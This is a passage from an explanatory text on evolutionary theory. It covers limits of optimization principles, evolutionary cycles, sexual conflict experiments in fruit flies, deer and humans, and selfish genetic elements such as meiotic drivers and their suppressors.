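| Raises deaths in proportion to the number of healthy hosts | (β − κ) / (α + d), not equivalent to R₀ |
| Raises deaths with the square of the number of healthy hosts | Nothing |
| Raises deaths in proportion to the number of all hosts | Nothing |

In the model with the square, the environment is one-dimensional but not monotone. With too few healthy hosts, the parasite has nobody to infect, and with too many, infected hosts die before they pass the parasite on. In the model that counts all hosts, the environment has two dimensions, because the parasite's success depends separately on the number of healthy hosts and the total number of hosts.

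### How an optimization principle fails

Gyllenberg and colleagues also answer the question without reference to environments, by looking only at which types can invade which. Apart from mild technical conditions, an optimization principle can fail to exist in only two ways. One is mutual exclusion, in which neither of two types can invade the other. The other is a weak rock–paper–scissors cycle. In a full cycle, Y can invade X, Z can invade Y, and X can invade Z:

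s_X(Y) > 0, s_Y(Z) > 0, s_Z(X) > 0

In a weak cycle, up to two of these values may be zero.

Two types coexist when each can invade the other. This counts as a weak cycle because the three types in a cycle need not be different. If two of them are X and the third is Y, the conditions become s_X(X) = 0, s_X(Y) > 0 and s_Y(X) > 0. The beaks at 0.1 and −0.1 satisfy these conditions, and so do hawks and doves.

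The shrubs show mutual exclusion. A plant with a 2-metre trunk fails in a population without trunks because it leaves 19 seeds against the residents' 20. A plant without a trunk also fails in a population of 2-metre plants, where it leaves 12 seeds against their 14. A 2-metre trunk can evolve only by way of a 1-metre one. No score for height can reproduce this, because the type with the higher score would have to be able to invade the other.

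Cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, rule out a single score, and so does mutual exclusion. Nothing else does, though this is less obvious. Suppose there are finitely many types, exactly one of each pair can invade the other, and there are no cycles. We can then score each type by how many others it can invade, and the type with the higher score always wins. The technical conditions extend this result to continuously varying traits, where there are infinitely many types to order.

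Dieckmann and Ferrière describe meeting the condition as "infinitely rare" and conclude that evolutionary optimization will almost never apply to natural systems. Metz and colleagues suspect that optimization principles are common in published models because biologists build simple models. Both points are fair, but a condition that is almost never met exactly can still hold approximately, just as a circle describes the Earth's orbit quite well. If one feature of the environment matters much more than the rest, a single score may predict nearly every contest. This is easier to believe of resistance to cold than of bluffing, bargaining or fighting, where success depends mainly on what others do, as it does in much of human social behaviour.

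The theorems have limits of their own. They assume large, well-mixed populations and no lasting genetic obstacle of the sickle-cell kind.

### Why optimality models still predict well

Ecologists have long predicted traits by calculating which value would maximize some measure of success, and the predictions are often right. Gyllenberg and colleagues consider the method basically flawed, but explain its success by arguing that an ESS maximizes invasion fitness in the environment that the ESS itself creates. A biologist who measures that environment has already included the effects of the competitors.

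In the stand of 2-metre plants, trunks of 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres would yield 12, 10, 14 and 13 seeds. An ecologist who measured the shade there would correctly predict 2 metres. In the original population of shrubs, the same calculation gives 20, 23, 19 and 13 seeds, which would wrongly suggest that evolution ends at 1 metre. The calculation can show why a trait suits the conditions in which we find it, but not which conditions evolution will produce. Gyllenberg and colleagues warn that it is therefore of little use for judging the effects of fishing rules or global warming, which alter the environment. The same limit applies to the claim that evolution optimized humans for reproductive success in their ancestral environment, because that environment included other evolving humans.

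### Cycles and progress in real populations

The side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, has three kinds of male. Dieckmann and Ferrière report that males defending large territories outcompete those that guard their mates when mate-guarding is common. Mate-guarders outcompete "sneakers", which steal matings, when sneakers are common. Sneakers outcompete territorial males when territorial males are common, which completes a rock–paper–scissors cycle. Similar cycles can arise among AI agents that train by playing against one another.

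In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues built such a cycle from three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain made a toxin that killed the sensitive second strain but not the resistant third. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker because making the toxin slows growth further. On a solid surface, where cells competed only with their neighbours, all three strains persisted. In a shaken flask the toxin-makers eliminated the sensitive cells, and the resistant cells then outcompeted the toxin-makers, leaving only the resistant strain. A cycle of advantages therefore does not always keep populations cycling. Because the experimenters chose the strains, the result shows that a cycle can maintain diversity, but not how often evolution produces one.

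In 2020, Sean Buskirk and colleagues found a case that had evolved by itself. During a 1,000-generation experiment with yeast, each new type replaced the one before, but a late type lost when it competed directly with the original ancestor. The ancestor carried a virus that made it produce a toxin and protected it against that toxin. Mutant viruses that had lost these functions spread because they competed better inside the cells. By the time the yeast lost its protection, the population no longer contained toxin-makers, so the loss did no harm until the experimenters brought the ancestor back. Nearly half of the roughly 140 populations acquired useful mutations in both the yeast and the virus, which makes such reversals possible in many of them but does not show that they occurred.

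The best evidence of steady progress comes from the 70,000-generation experiment with *E. coli*, which Richard Lenski started with 12 populations in 1988. The bacteria live in flasks with a little glucose, under the same conditions every day. After 50,000 generations they grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor in direct competition, and although the improvement had slowed, it showed no sign of stopping. In 2002 Arjan de Visser and Lenski checked for hidden cycles by running 315 competitions between samples from different stages of one population's first 20,000 generations. How samples did against the ancestor generally predicted how later samples did against earlier ones, as it should if a single scale ranks them all.

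The environment in these flasks is about as close to one-dimensional as biologists can make it, since the bacteria compete mainly for one sugar. But when Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced DNA from 60,000 generations of the experiment, they found in 2017 that at least nine of the 12 populations had split into lineages that coexisted for many thousands of generations. In the best-studied population, one lineage lives partly on substances that the other releases, so the bacteria have added a second dimension to their environment. Both lineages are far fitter than the ancestor, but neither is simply fitter than the other, because each spreads when it is rare.

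## Sexual conflict within a shared genome, from 1979

Males cannot replace females the way one strain of bacteria can replace another, because each sex needs the other to breed. The two sexes also inherit nearly all the same genes, which have to build both kinds of body. According to *Reappraising Sexual Coevolution and the Sex Roles*, the British zoologist Geoff Parker published the first formal theory of conflict between the sexes in 1979, after many years of watching dung flies mate. Parker showed that a gene that helps males mate can spread even if it harms their partners.

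Parker (2006) points out that males and females can have different best values for a trait without being in conflict, provided both can reach them at once. If males of some species do best at 100 kilograms and females at 70, and the same genes can build both, neither sex is worse off. Biologists distinguish two situations in which the sexes do conflict.

Intralocus conflict occurs at one gene, where a sexually antagonistic allele benefits one sex and harms the other. Interlocus conflict occurs between different genes, some of which shape a male trait, such as the chemistry of semen, while others shape a female trait that counters it. Prasad, Bedhomme and colleagues (2007), in *An Evolutionary Cost of Separate Genders Revealed by Male-Limited Evolution*, liken intralocus conflict to a tug-of-war and interlocus conflict to an arms race.

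### Averaging over the sexes

Every child has one mother and one father. Males as a group therefore supply exactly half of the next generation's genes on the ordinary chromosomes (those other than X and Y), even if a few males do all the fathering. Selection on an allele there follows the average of its effects in the two sexes:

net effect = ½ × effect in males + ½ × effect in females

Suppose each copy of an allele raises a male's reproduction by 6 per cent and lowers a female's by 4 per cent, relative to others of the same sex. The average effect is +1 per cent. If the allele starts at a frequency of 10 per cent, its frequency is about 10.5 per cent in successful sperm and 9.6 per cent in successful eggs. Fertilization combines the two, so the allele starts the next generation at about 10.1 per cent in both sons and daughters.

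The allele keeps spreading until everyone has two copies, by which time females leave about 8 per cent fewer offspring than before. If the allele helped males take matings from rivals, that advantage disappears once every male has it. With equal numbers of each sex, the average male has exactly as many offspring as the average female, so males also end up with about 8 per cent fewer, and MAX-B is violated again.

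Selection weights the sexes differently in other parts of the genome. A mother gives an X chromosome to every child, but a father gives one only to daughters, so two-thirds of the X chromosomes in each generation come from mothers. The Y passes from father to son, and mitochondria pass only through mothers. The table shows what happens to an allele with the same effects in each part of the genome.

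| Location of the allele | Weight of males | Weight of females | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chromosome | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1% |
| X chromosome | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.7% |
| Y chromosome | 1 | 0 | +6% |
| Mitochondria | 0 | 1 | −4% |

The X can still favour males if the allele is recessive, meaning that it has no effect in a female unless she has two copies. While the allele is rare, hardly any females have two copies, but every male who carries it benefits because males have only one X. The net effect is then +2 per cent, and the allele spreads until it reaches a frequency of about 38 per cent, where the 8 per cent loss to females with two copies balances the gain to males.

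### Fruit flies that evolve as one sex

If shared genes hold each sex back, selection acting on only one sex should make that sex fitter and the other less fit. William Rice first tested this with selection on females. For 29 generations, he made a pair of eye-colour markers in fruit flies act as if they determined femaleness, so that nearby alleles that benefited females could accumulate. Males that received these stretches of chromosome were less fit, as expected. But females that received them were no fitter, perhaps because 29 generations was too little time for new mutations to accumulate.

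In a 1996 experiment, Rice bred males with females whose two X chromosomes were joined together, so fathers passed almost their whole genome, including the X, to their sons. Each generation's mates came from a separate stock, so the females did not evolve along with the males. After 41 generations the males mated faster, got more females to mate again, and had sperm that competed better against rivals' sperm. UC Santa Cruz, where Rice worked, reported that the males' seminal fluid had also become more toxic to their mates. The males' genes no longer had to work in female bodies, and the females could not evolve defences. Because the males had escaped both kinds of conflict at once, the experiment could not show how much each kind had mattered.

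Prasad and colleagues repeated the design to study conflict within individual genes. In each of four populations, they passed over 99 per cent of the genome from father to son for 25 generations, using 1,040 males each generation. Four control populations evolved normally. They then bred both males and females with the evolved genomes. The males were 15 per cent fitter than control males, and the females were 10 per cent less fit than control females. Both sexes grew more slowly and weighed less than controls, as males normally do compared with females. Averaged over the sexes, the change in fitness was too small to distinguish from zero.

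Some of the male gain may have been adaptation to the special females, because the researchers tested the males with females of the same kind. That would not explain why females with these genomes did worse. This seems to be the best evidence that a normal population of flies contains many alleles that help one sex and harm the other.

Another method compares how the same genome performs in each sex. In 2001 Adam Chippindale and colleagues cloned sets of fruit-fly chromosomes and put each set into both males and females. Sets that made successful adult males tended to make unsuccessful adult females. But when the researchers included survival before adulthood, they found no correlation between male and female fitness. Innocenti and Morrow (2010), in *The Sexually Antagonistic Genes of Drosophila melanogaster*, found a correlation of −0.52 between male and female fitness across 100 genomes.

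Later work has not always replicated the result. *Investigating the interaction between inter-locus and intra-locus sexual conflict using hemiclonal analysis* (2022) reports that the correlation was significantly positive across 39 genomes from a direct descendant of Chippindale's fly population. Infection could also bias such tests. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that mothers pass to their young, can make uninfected females infertile with infected males. In the simulations of *Wolbachia infection can bias estimates of intralocus sexual conflict*, this produced a spurious negative correlation if uninfected males were more fertile.

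A positive correlation does not rule out conflict either. Most genes that make a fly sickly do so in both sexes, which raises the correlation. According to *Cross‐sex genetic correlations for fitness and fitness components*, the correlation becomes negative only if divergent selection on the sexes is strong relative to the genetic variation they share. The experiments that restricted evolution to one sex avoid this problem because they changed the selection and measured the result.

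### Forty-seven generations of monogamy

In 1999, Brett Holland and Rice tested the arms race by imposing monogamy on fruit flies, which are normally promiscuous. Lifelong monogamy removes the conflict because both mates have the same number of offspring, so a male that reduces his mate's reproduction reduces his own equally. They kept two lines with one randomly chosen male per female and two control lines with three males per female, and founded each generation from the offspring of 100 females per line.

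After 47 generations, males from the monogamous lines did less harm to females, and females from those lines were less able to resist harm. Holland (2002), in *Sexual Selection Fails to Promote Adaptation to a New Environment*, reports that the monogamous lines had a net reproductive rate about 30 per cent higher than the controls'. This rate combines the number of offspring, their survival and how fast they develop. Competition among males had apparently been reducing the population's reproductive output by a large amount.

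Critics suggested that the monogamous lines had become more inbred, or that their males had evolved to be smaller and so did less damage. Rice and Holland (2005), in *Experimentally Enforced Monogamy*, calculated that the monogamous lines would become inbred as fast as an ideal population of 200, and the controls as fast as one of at most 239. This difference would have almost no effect over 47 generations, and inbreeding should in any case have lowered the reproductive rate. When Rice and Holland replaced mating system with body size in their statistical analysis, size predicted only one of the seven significant results.

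These replies are convincing, but an experiment with two lines of each kind cannot give a precise figure. Other monogamy experiments have found weaker effects. Holland kept flies at stressful temperatures for 36 generations, with either one male or four per female, and found no difference in how much harm the males did, perhaps because they had less time with the females. *Precopulatory but not postcopulatory male reproductive traits diverge* (2017) reports that monogamy changed the traits males use to obtain matings but not those that matter afterwards, even though seminal fluid, which acts after mating, is a main source of the harm.

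### Red deer, sheep and people

Researchers have followed individual red deer on the Scottish island of Rum since 1971. Foerster, Coulson and colleagues (2007), in *Sexually antagonistic genetic variation for fitness in red deer*, used a family tree of 3,559 animals and measured fitness by how much each deer contributed to the population's growth. Successful stags had relatively unsuccessful daughters. The estimated genetic correlation between male and female fitness was −0.95, which would mean that genes that increase fitness in males almost always reduce it in females.

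The estimate is much less certain than it looks, because its standard error is 0.42 and the comparison of stags with their daughters included only 33 fathers. The estimated correlation for reproduction alone was −1.38, which is impossible because correlations cannot go below −1. When Foerster and colleagues used the number of surviving offspring instead, they found no significant genetic effect. The data support some conflict in red deer but don't establish how much. Fathers' success predicted lower success in their daughters but did not predict their sons' success, which would make sense if the alleles are on the X chromosome. *The Intersexual Genetic Correlation for Lifetime Fitness in the Wild* (Brommer, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2007) estimated a correlation of −0.85 from more than 7,000 collared flycatchers, but with a standard error of 0.6, so the true value could easily be zero.

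Soay sheep live wild in the St Kilda islands, where rams with large horns win more fights over ewes. In 2006 Matthew Robinson and colleagues reported that selection on horns acts in opposite directions in the two sexes. But this conflict may not be the main reason horns still vary. In 2013 Susan Johnston and colleagues traced most of the genetic variation in horn size to one gene, with an allele for larger horns that improves breeding success and an allele for smaller horns that improves survival. Sheep with one copy of each did best overall, much like people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele.

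In *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans*, Ruzicka, Holman and Connallon (2022) analysed 115,531 men and 133,490 women in the UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health data from volunteers. All were at least 45, so nearly all had finished having children. Boys and girls start life with the same allele frequencies on the non-sex chromosomes, so a difference between adult men and women may mean that an allele affected survival differently in each sex. Ruzicka and colleagues also counted the adults' children to work out how often men and women had passed each allele on.

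They examined about a million places in the genome and compared the results with data in which they had shuffled the labels at random. The measure of difference between adult men and women was on average 3 per cent higher than in the shuffled data, and the measure based on numbers of children was 1.7 per cent higher. These effects are tiny. For an allele at a frequency of 50 per cent, the average score among adults corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 percentage points between men and women, nearly all of it due to chance. No single place in the genome passed the test for significance, so the evidence comes only from adding up many weak signals.

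Two kinds of artefact can produce such signals. One arises because laboratories read DNA in short fragments and use software to work out where each belongs. If a stretch of the Y chromosome resembles a stretch elsewhere, the software may misplace it, and men will then seem to have an allele that women lack. Katja Kasimatis and colleagues had traced eight apparent findings in the Biobank to such errors. The filters that Ruzicka and colleagues applied removed all eight.

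Volunteering is harder to correct for. If an allele makes men keener than women to join a study, it will be more common among male participants than female ones, even if it doesn't affect survival. Nicola Pirastu and colleagues found larger genetic differences between the sexes in studies that recruit volunteers than in those that enrol people in other ways. Ruzicka and colleagues reply that the volunteer studies were also larger and so more likely to detect a difference, but they accept that volunteering probably explains part of the result for adults.

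The result for numbers of children avoids both problems, because it compares allele frequencies in the people studied with those in the genes they passed on. To separate antagonism from effects that differ only in strength, Ruzicka and colleagues multiplied each allele's effect in men by its effect in women. A negative product means the allele helps one sex and harms the other. Negative products were about 2 per cent larger than in shuffled data, and positive ones about 8 per cent larger. Human alleles therefore seem to affect the sexes more in the same direction than in opposite directions, with some antagonism as well. Ruzicka and Connallon (2022), in *An unbiased test reveals no enrichment of sexually antagonistic polymorphisms*, found signs of antagonism on both the X and the ordinary chromosomes, with no excess on the X.

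Harper, Janicke and Morrow (2021), in *Systematic review reveals multiple sexually antagonistic polymorphisms affecting human disease*, searched the literature for individual examples. They found no suitable studies using evolutionary biologists' terms, so the 51 candidates they identified all came from searches using medical terms. Many of these may be real, but an allele that raises the risk of a disease in one sex and lowers it in the other doesn't necessarily affect how many children people have.

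### How far the sexes can separate

Rice and Holland (1997) note that genes active in only one sex are neutral in the other, which lets selection shape each sex separately. If a further genetic change switched off the allele from the earlier example in females, the allele's net effect would rise from +1 per cent to half of 6, or +3 per cent, so selection favours such a change. Similar results follow when a gene is duplicated and one copy specializes in the testes, or when an allele becomes dominant in the sex it benefits and recessive in the sex it harms. Some genes are active only when inherited from a particular parent, which can also reduce the conflict.

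Visible differences between males and females show that some of this has happened, but the process may be incomplete. Men are taller than women on average, yet studies of modern populations have found that taller men tend to have more children and taller women fewer. Pennell and Morrow (2013), in *Two sexes, one genome*, conclude that the conflict can end for particular traits but perhaps never for a whole genome, because of how genes affect some traits and because selection changes. Ruzicka, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide sexually antagonistic variants reveal long-standing constraints on sexual dimorphism*, searched the DNA of 202 lines of fruit flies for antagonistic alleles and found that the candidate alleles had persisted across populations around the world. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, add that such solutions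 usually deal with the effects of a conflict and leave its source in place; duplicating one gene, for example, does not resolve conflicts over other genes.

### One objective or two

Ågren and colleagues compare the sex of the body a gene is in to the temperature or humidity around it. On that view, males and females are two environments in which every ordinary gene spends equal time, and an allele that does well in one may do badly in the other. Conflict at one gene is then a trade-off within a single objective, like the haulage firm's problem. Inheritance fixes the exchange rate between the sexes in advance, so a gain in males cancels an equal loss in females. In the example, the allele's net advantage is +1 per cent whether it is rare or common.

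The average of male and female fitness is not quite the objective that people usually have in mind, because it isn't any individual's own fitness, and both sexes may fall short of what would suit them best. The weights on male and female fitness also differ for the X, the Y and the mitochondria. Selection on mitochondria gives males no weight, so a mitochondrial allele that made them infertile could spread if it helped females slightly. The genome as a whole therefore doesn't have one set of weights, although the Y and the mitochondria contain few genes, which limits how much this matters.

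Conflict between different genes is more like the concert. Suppose an allele active only in males gives them 6 per cent more matings but harms their mates, which leave 4 per cent fewer offspring. A male with the allele does about 1.8 per cent better than other males, so it spreads. Once every male has it, no male gains extra matings, and everyone leaves 4 per cent fewer offspring. Suppose an allele of another gene then protects females completely from this harm but reduces their offspring by 1 per cent. Protected females do about 3 per cent better than the rest, so this allele spreads too. Once every female has it, everyone leaves 1 per cent fewer offspring than before either allele appeared.

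The protective allele has no fixed effect on fitness. It raises a female's fitness by about 3 per cent when all the males are harmful and lowers it by 1 per cent when none are. Averaging over the sexes doesn't produce a fixed value, because each allele's effect depends on how common the other one is. Restricting each gene's activity to one sex wouldn't remove this dependence, since the harmful allele is already inactive in females.

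The mating system can determine the direction of selection. Under lifelong monogamy with randomly chosen mates, a harmful male would gain no extra matings and would bear the whole 4 per cent loss himself, so selection would remove the allele. The traits that selection favoured in ancestral men and women therefore depended partly on how long couples stayed together and how often either partner had children with someone else.

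## Selfish genetic elements, from 1980

In most of the examples so far, an individual with two different alleles passed each to half its offspring, so an allele could spread only by changing how many offspring some individual left. In April 1980, *Nature* published two papers arguing that DNA can also spread without doing anything for the organism. The biologists Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza described cells as "environments in which DNA sequences can replicate, mutate, and so evolve" (quoted in The Finch and Pea's *Quote of the day*, 2012). A sequence that makes extra copies of itself inside cells can accumulate there whether or not it helps the organism.

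Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, arrived at the idea independently. They used it to explain why some salamanders and lilies have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, though these species can hardly need 20 times as many genes. They compared the surplus to "a not-too-harmful parasite". They estimated that 1,000 extra letters in a genome of a billion might reduce an organism's fitness by a millionth, in which case selection would need several million generations to remove them.

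Neither paper claimed to be the first on the subject. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) traces it back to 1928, when Sergey Gershenson reported an X chromosome in fruit flies that made its male carriers father mostly daughters. He saw that it could drive a population extinct. In 1945 the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote that certain surplus chromosomes in plants "need only be useful to themselves". Biologists now use the term selfish genetic element for any piece of DNA that raises its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same body.

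### Ways around fair inheritance

The *t* haplotype is a variant stretch of chromosome 17 in house mice. A male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). Its genes make substances that can disrupt tail control in all his developing sperm. Sperm with the *t* also make a protein that stays inside them and partly restores normal swimming. The other sperm swim badly and seldom reach an egg. Biologists call such biased transmission drive, and the DNA responsible a driver.

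Mice with two copies of the *t* die or are sterile, depending on the variant. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when two carriers mate, the average litter falls from seven pups to four. This is about the drop we should expect if every pup with two copies dies, since a father who passes the *t* to 90 per cent of his pups and a mother who passes it to half will give two copies to 45 per cent. These losses help keep the *t* from spreading to the whole population, and the share of carriers in wild populations ranges from zero to about 30 per cent.

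The *t* also seems to alter behaviour. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* found that carriers are more likely to leave home. In the model from *Selfish migrants*, the *t*'s disadvantages favour versions that make carriers move away, presumably because migrants are more likely to meet mates that don't carry it.

Transposable elements, or jumping genes, move around the genome. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s. Some cut themselves out and reinsert elsewhere, while others make an RNA copy that is converted to DNA at another site. Half of a carrier's offspring inherit an element that sits on one chromosome. If the element places a second copy on a different chromosome pair, three-quarters inherit at least one. Most insertions do little harm, but some break important genes and cause diseases such as haemophilia. Ågren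 and Clark estimate that jumping genes make up 30 to 80 per cent of the genome in many animals and plants, though cells have silenced a large number of them.

Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen but generally pass on their mitochondria only through seeds. Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds, and its pollen fathers 100 more on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production and frees enough resources for 10 extra seeds will spread, because it passes to 110 offspring instead of 100. A gene in the cell nucleus passes to half of the plant's offspring, whether through seeds or pollen, so the mutation cuts its expected number of copies from 100 to 55. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production can therefore spread in turn, and botanists have found these "restorer" genes in many of the species where mitochondria cause male sterility.

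### A driver that harms its carriers

Consider a driver that carriers of either sex pass to 90 per cent of their eggs or sperm, and that cuts carriers' survival by 30 per cent. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual leaves two offspring on average. A carrier leaves 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and 90 per cent of those inherit the driver. While the driver is rare, so that nearly every carrier has one copy, its numbers multiply each generation by

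2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26

The driver becomes about a hundred times as common in 20 generations, although its carriers leave 30 per cent fewer offspring than their neighbours each generation. An allele that had the same effect on survival but was inherited fairly would multiply by 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 each generation and soon vanish. In the Price equation, the driver's selection term is negative, but the driver spreads because its transmission term is positive and larger. Fisher's theorem does not apply to this case because it assumes fair inheritance.

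If two copies do no more harm than one, the driver keeps spreading until every individual has it. It then has no other allele left to displace, so its advantage is gone, but the 30 per cent loss of survival remains. MAX-B fails here, and so does MAX-D, since every individual now has a worse phenotype than its ancestors had.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If the bias worked only in males, as it does with the *t*, the driver's growth would be 0.98, the average of 1.26 in males and 0.7 in females, and it would slowly die out. To spread, a driver that works in only one sex has to do less harm to carriers with a single copy than one that works in both.

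### Why other genes gain by suppressing it

A gene on another chromosome reaches half of a carrier's surviving offspring with or without the bias, so it gains nothing to offset the loss of survival. Suppose an allele of such a gene blocks the driver completely, restoring fair transmission and normal survival, but itself reduces survival by 5 per cent. The table shows how many copies of each gene a carrier of the driver passes on for each copy it carries.

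| Gene in the carrier's body | Driver active | Driver suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| Its rival on the matching chromosome | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| A gene on another chromosome | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Suppression harms the driver and any genes close to it on its chromosome that offspring usually inherit with it, but benefits every other gene. The suppressor belongs to the bottom row, so it spreads wherever the driver is common. Individuals with both the driver and the suppressor then pass on 0.95 copies of the driver each, while individuals without the driver pass on 1 copy of its rival, so the driver becomes less common.

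In fruit flies, the driver Segregation Distorter kills sperm that lack it, yet its frequency stays below 10 per cent in populations around the world. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) tested 90 strains from North Carolina and found that 52 had suppressors on other chromosomes or elsewhere out of the driver's reach. Males that carried the driver averaged 225 offspring if they also had one strong suppressor on the X chromosome, and 104 if they did not. Some of these suppressors may have spread for other reasons, since they are also common in Texas, where the driver is absent.

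The driver kills only sperm that carry enough copies of a repeated sequence, its target. Ågren and Clark note that this can produce a rock–paper–scissors cycle. The driver displaces chromosomes that have the target. Chromosomes with neither driver nor target are immune and avoid the driver's costs, so they displace the driver. Once it is gone, chromosomes with the target can return, apparently because flies do slightly worse without the sequence. As with the lizards, no single score can rank the three, because each can be displaced by one of the others.

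### The parliament of genes

If genes in one body can gain at one another's expense, it is odd that bodies work so well. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren call this the paradox of the organism in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (2023). Egbert Leigh suggested an answer in 1971, when he compared the genome to a parliament. A selfish element reduces the transmission of nearly all the other genes. Because there are thousands of them, sooner or later one will mutate into a suppressor and spread.

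Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this happens. They studied genes that gain by distorting a trait away from the value that is best for the individual. Gershenson's X chromosome, for example, gains when a father has more daughters, because his sons do not inherit his X. Leigh called the genes that benefit from a given distortion the cabal, and the rest the commonwealth.

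Their simplest model has a large population that mates at random. One copy of the distorter is enough to produce its effect. A suppressor is sure to arise on another chromosome, blocks the distorter completely, acts only when the distorter is present, and costs the same however strong the distorter is. Let *c* be the survival that carriers lose to the distortion, and let them pass the distorter to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of their offspring. The distorter spreads from rarity if

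c < t(1 − c)

For the driver in the table, *t* is 0.8, and 0.3 is less than 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The suppressor then spreads if it lowers fitness by less than *c*. If suppression lowers fitness by 1 per cent, a distorter that lowers its carriers' fitness by 0.5 per cent will persist, while one that lowers it by 30 per cent will disappear.

A distorter's mildness protects it only briefly, because mutants that distort more strongly replace it as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. The harm may eventually exceed 1 per cent, and the suppressor then spreads and eliminates them. Large distortions last only where suppression itself is very harmful, and Scott and West think it usually does little harm. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, the X-linked gene *Dox* can make more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring female. Its suppressor, *Nmy*, began as a copy of *Dox*. Cells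 use RNA from *Nmy* to destroy the messenger RNA that *Dox* produces, which probably takes very little energy.

Suppressors may take a long time to arise, so Scott and West also modelled the wait. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is roughly

k × θ / (1 − θ)

where *k* is the strength of one distorter and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. The fraction is the average wait for a suppressor divided by the interval between one distorter and the next. Scott and West estimate that the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters, those on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, make up about 4 per cent of a woman's genome. The average distortion would then be about 4 per cent of *k*. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate changes nothing, because distorters and suppressors both arrive faster in the same proportion.

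Crosses between fruit-fly species can produce strongly skewed sex ratios, because the hybrids inherit sex-ratio distorters without the suppressors that had silenced them. In one species with a different kind of distorter, a suppressor spread through the population in about five generations.

But the models leave out jumping genes, and drivers like the *t* and Segregation Distorter that gain by disabling rival sperm. Scott and West exclude these because no gene benefits from the damage they do to the body, so selection on every gene, including the driver, favours reducing it. This is a fair reason for excluding them when explaining why traits such as the sex ratio stay close to the individual's best value, but the damage can still be large, as the mouse litters show. The models also follow only one trait at a time. Twenty mild distorters that each reduced fitness by 0.5 per cent through a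 different trait would all escape suppression, and together they would reduce it by nearly 10 per cent.

The rest of the genome does not always suppress a driver quickly. *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that have stayed at stable intermediate frequencies for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, discuss *Stellate*, a fruit-fly driver that biologists had long considered a relic, largely silenced by suppressors. New genetic work indicates that it is probably still active in wild populations. They also report that most claims of biased transmission in humans are preliminary or conflicting, so it is still unclear whether people have drivers at all.

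New selfish elements also keep appearing. In some nematode worms, mothers that carry a toxin–antidote element put a poison in all their eggs, and only offspring that inherit the element can make the antidote. *Recurrent evolution of selfishness from an essential tRNA synthetase in Caenorhabditis tropicalis* (2025) found that such elements had arisen repeatedly from a gene the worms need to live. *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host* reports that such an element can also benefit its bearers apart from the poisoning, so elements that are transmitted unfairly do not always harm their bearers.

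Leigh's argument therefore supports individual fitness as a good approximation for many traits. It gives no guarantee for any particular one.

### Whether all genes share a goal

Someone who thinks evolution has a single objective could reply that the right unit to look at is the gene. Richard Dawkins asked in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), "what is a single selfish gene trying to do?", and the answer for every gene is to make more copies of itself. The driver and the suppressor both spread because of what they do for their own copies. *Inteins, introns, and homing endonucleases* avoids the word "selfish" for genetic parasites because all genes are selfish in Dawkins's sense.

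The reply is right about the kind of goal, but goals of the same kind can conflict. In the table, the driver's activity raises one gene's score from 0.95 to 1.26 and lowers the others to 0.14 and 0.70. A gene-centred view therefore has a separate objective for each row rather than one shared by all of them.

Adding the scores together does not help, because the total measures the reproduction of individuals, which the driver reduces as it spreads. Every surviving offspring has two copies of the gene at the driver's locus, whichever versions they are, so the total number of copies is twice the number of survivors. The average of 1.26 and 0.14 is 0.70, the carrier's own reproductive success relative to everyone else's. If we instead counted only copies of whichever allele wins, every outcome would be a success, as with the bottle cap.

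The right-hand column of the table shows when the genes' separate goals coincide. Under fair transmission all of them score 0.95, and anything that helped the body leave more offspring would raise every score equally. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* likewise says that adaptation in sexual species relies on the fairness of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, whereas in asexual lineages all the genes share one fate anyway. People who speak of what would best spread a person's genes assume that those genes spread together. This is probably close to the truth for most human genes, at least where only the person's own reproduction is at stake.

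Some biologists object to describing genes as having goals. In a 2006 review of a book on genetic conflict, the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth complained that genes "do not 'want' anything" and that evolution is a mechanical process of changing frequencies. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, defend the habit on one condition. They say a biologist may ask what a gene would do if it were trying to maximize its transmission, but must then build a mathematical model to check that the answer holds without assuming that the gene has goals. The driver meets this condition, because the figure of 1.26 depends only on survival and inheritance.

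Even correctly identifying a gene's goal may not be enough to predict what evolves. Ågren and Patten use a distinction between a gene's agenda and its power. The X chromosome's agenda favours females, but its power depends on details such as dominance, which is why the recessive allele in the earlier example could spread there. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, are usually inherited from one parent, like mitochondria, so their genes should conflict with nuclear genes in the same way. But Ågren and Patten report that such conflicts seem to be extremely rare, which is harder to explain.

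## Genomic imprinting, from 1984

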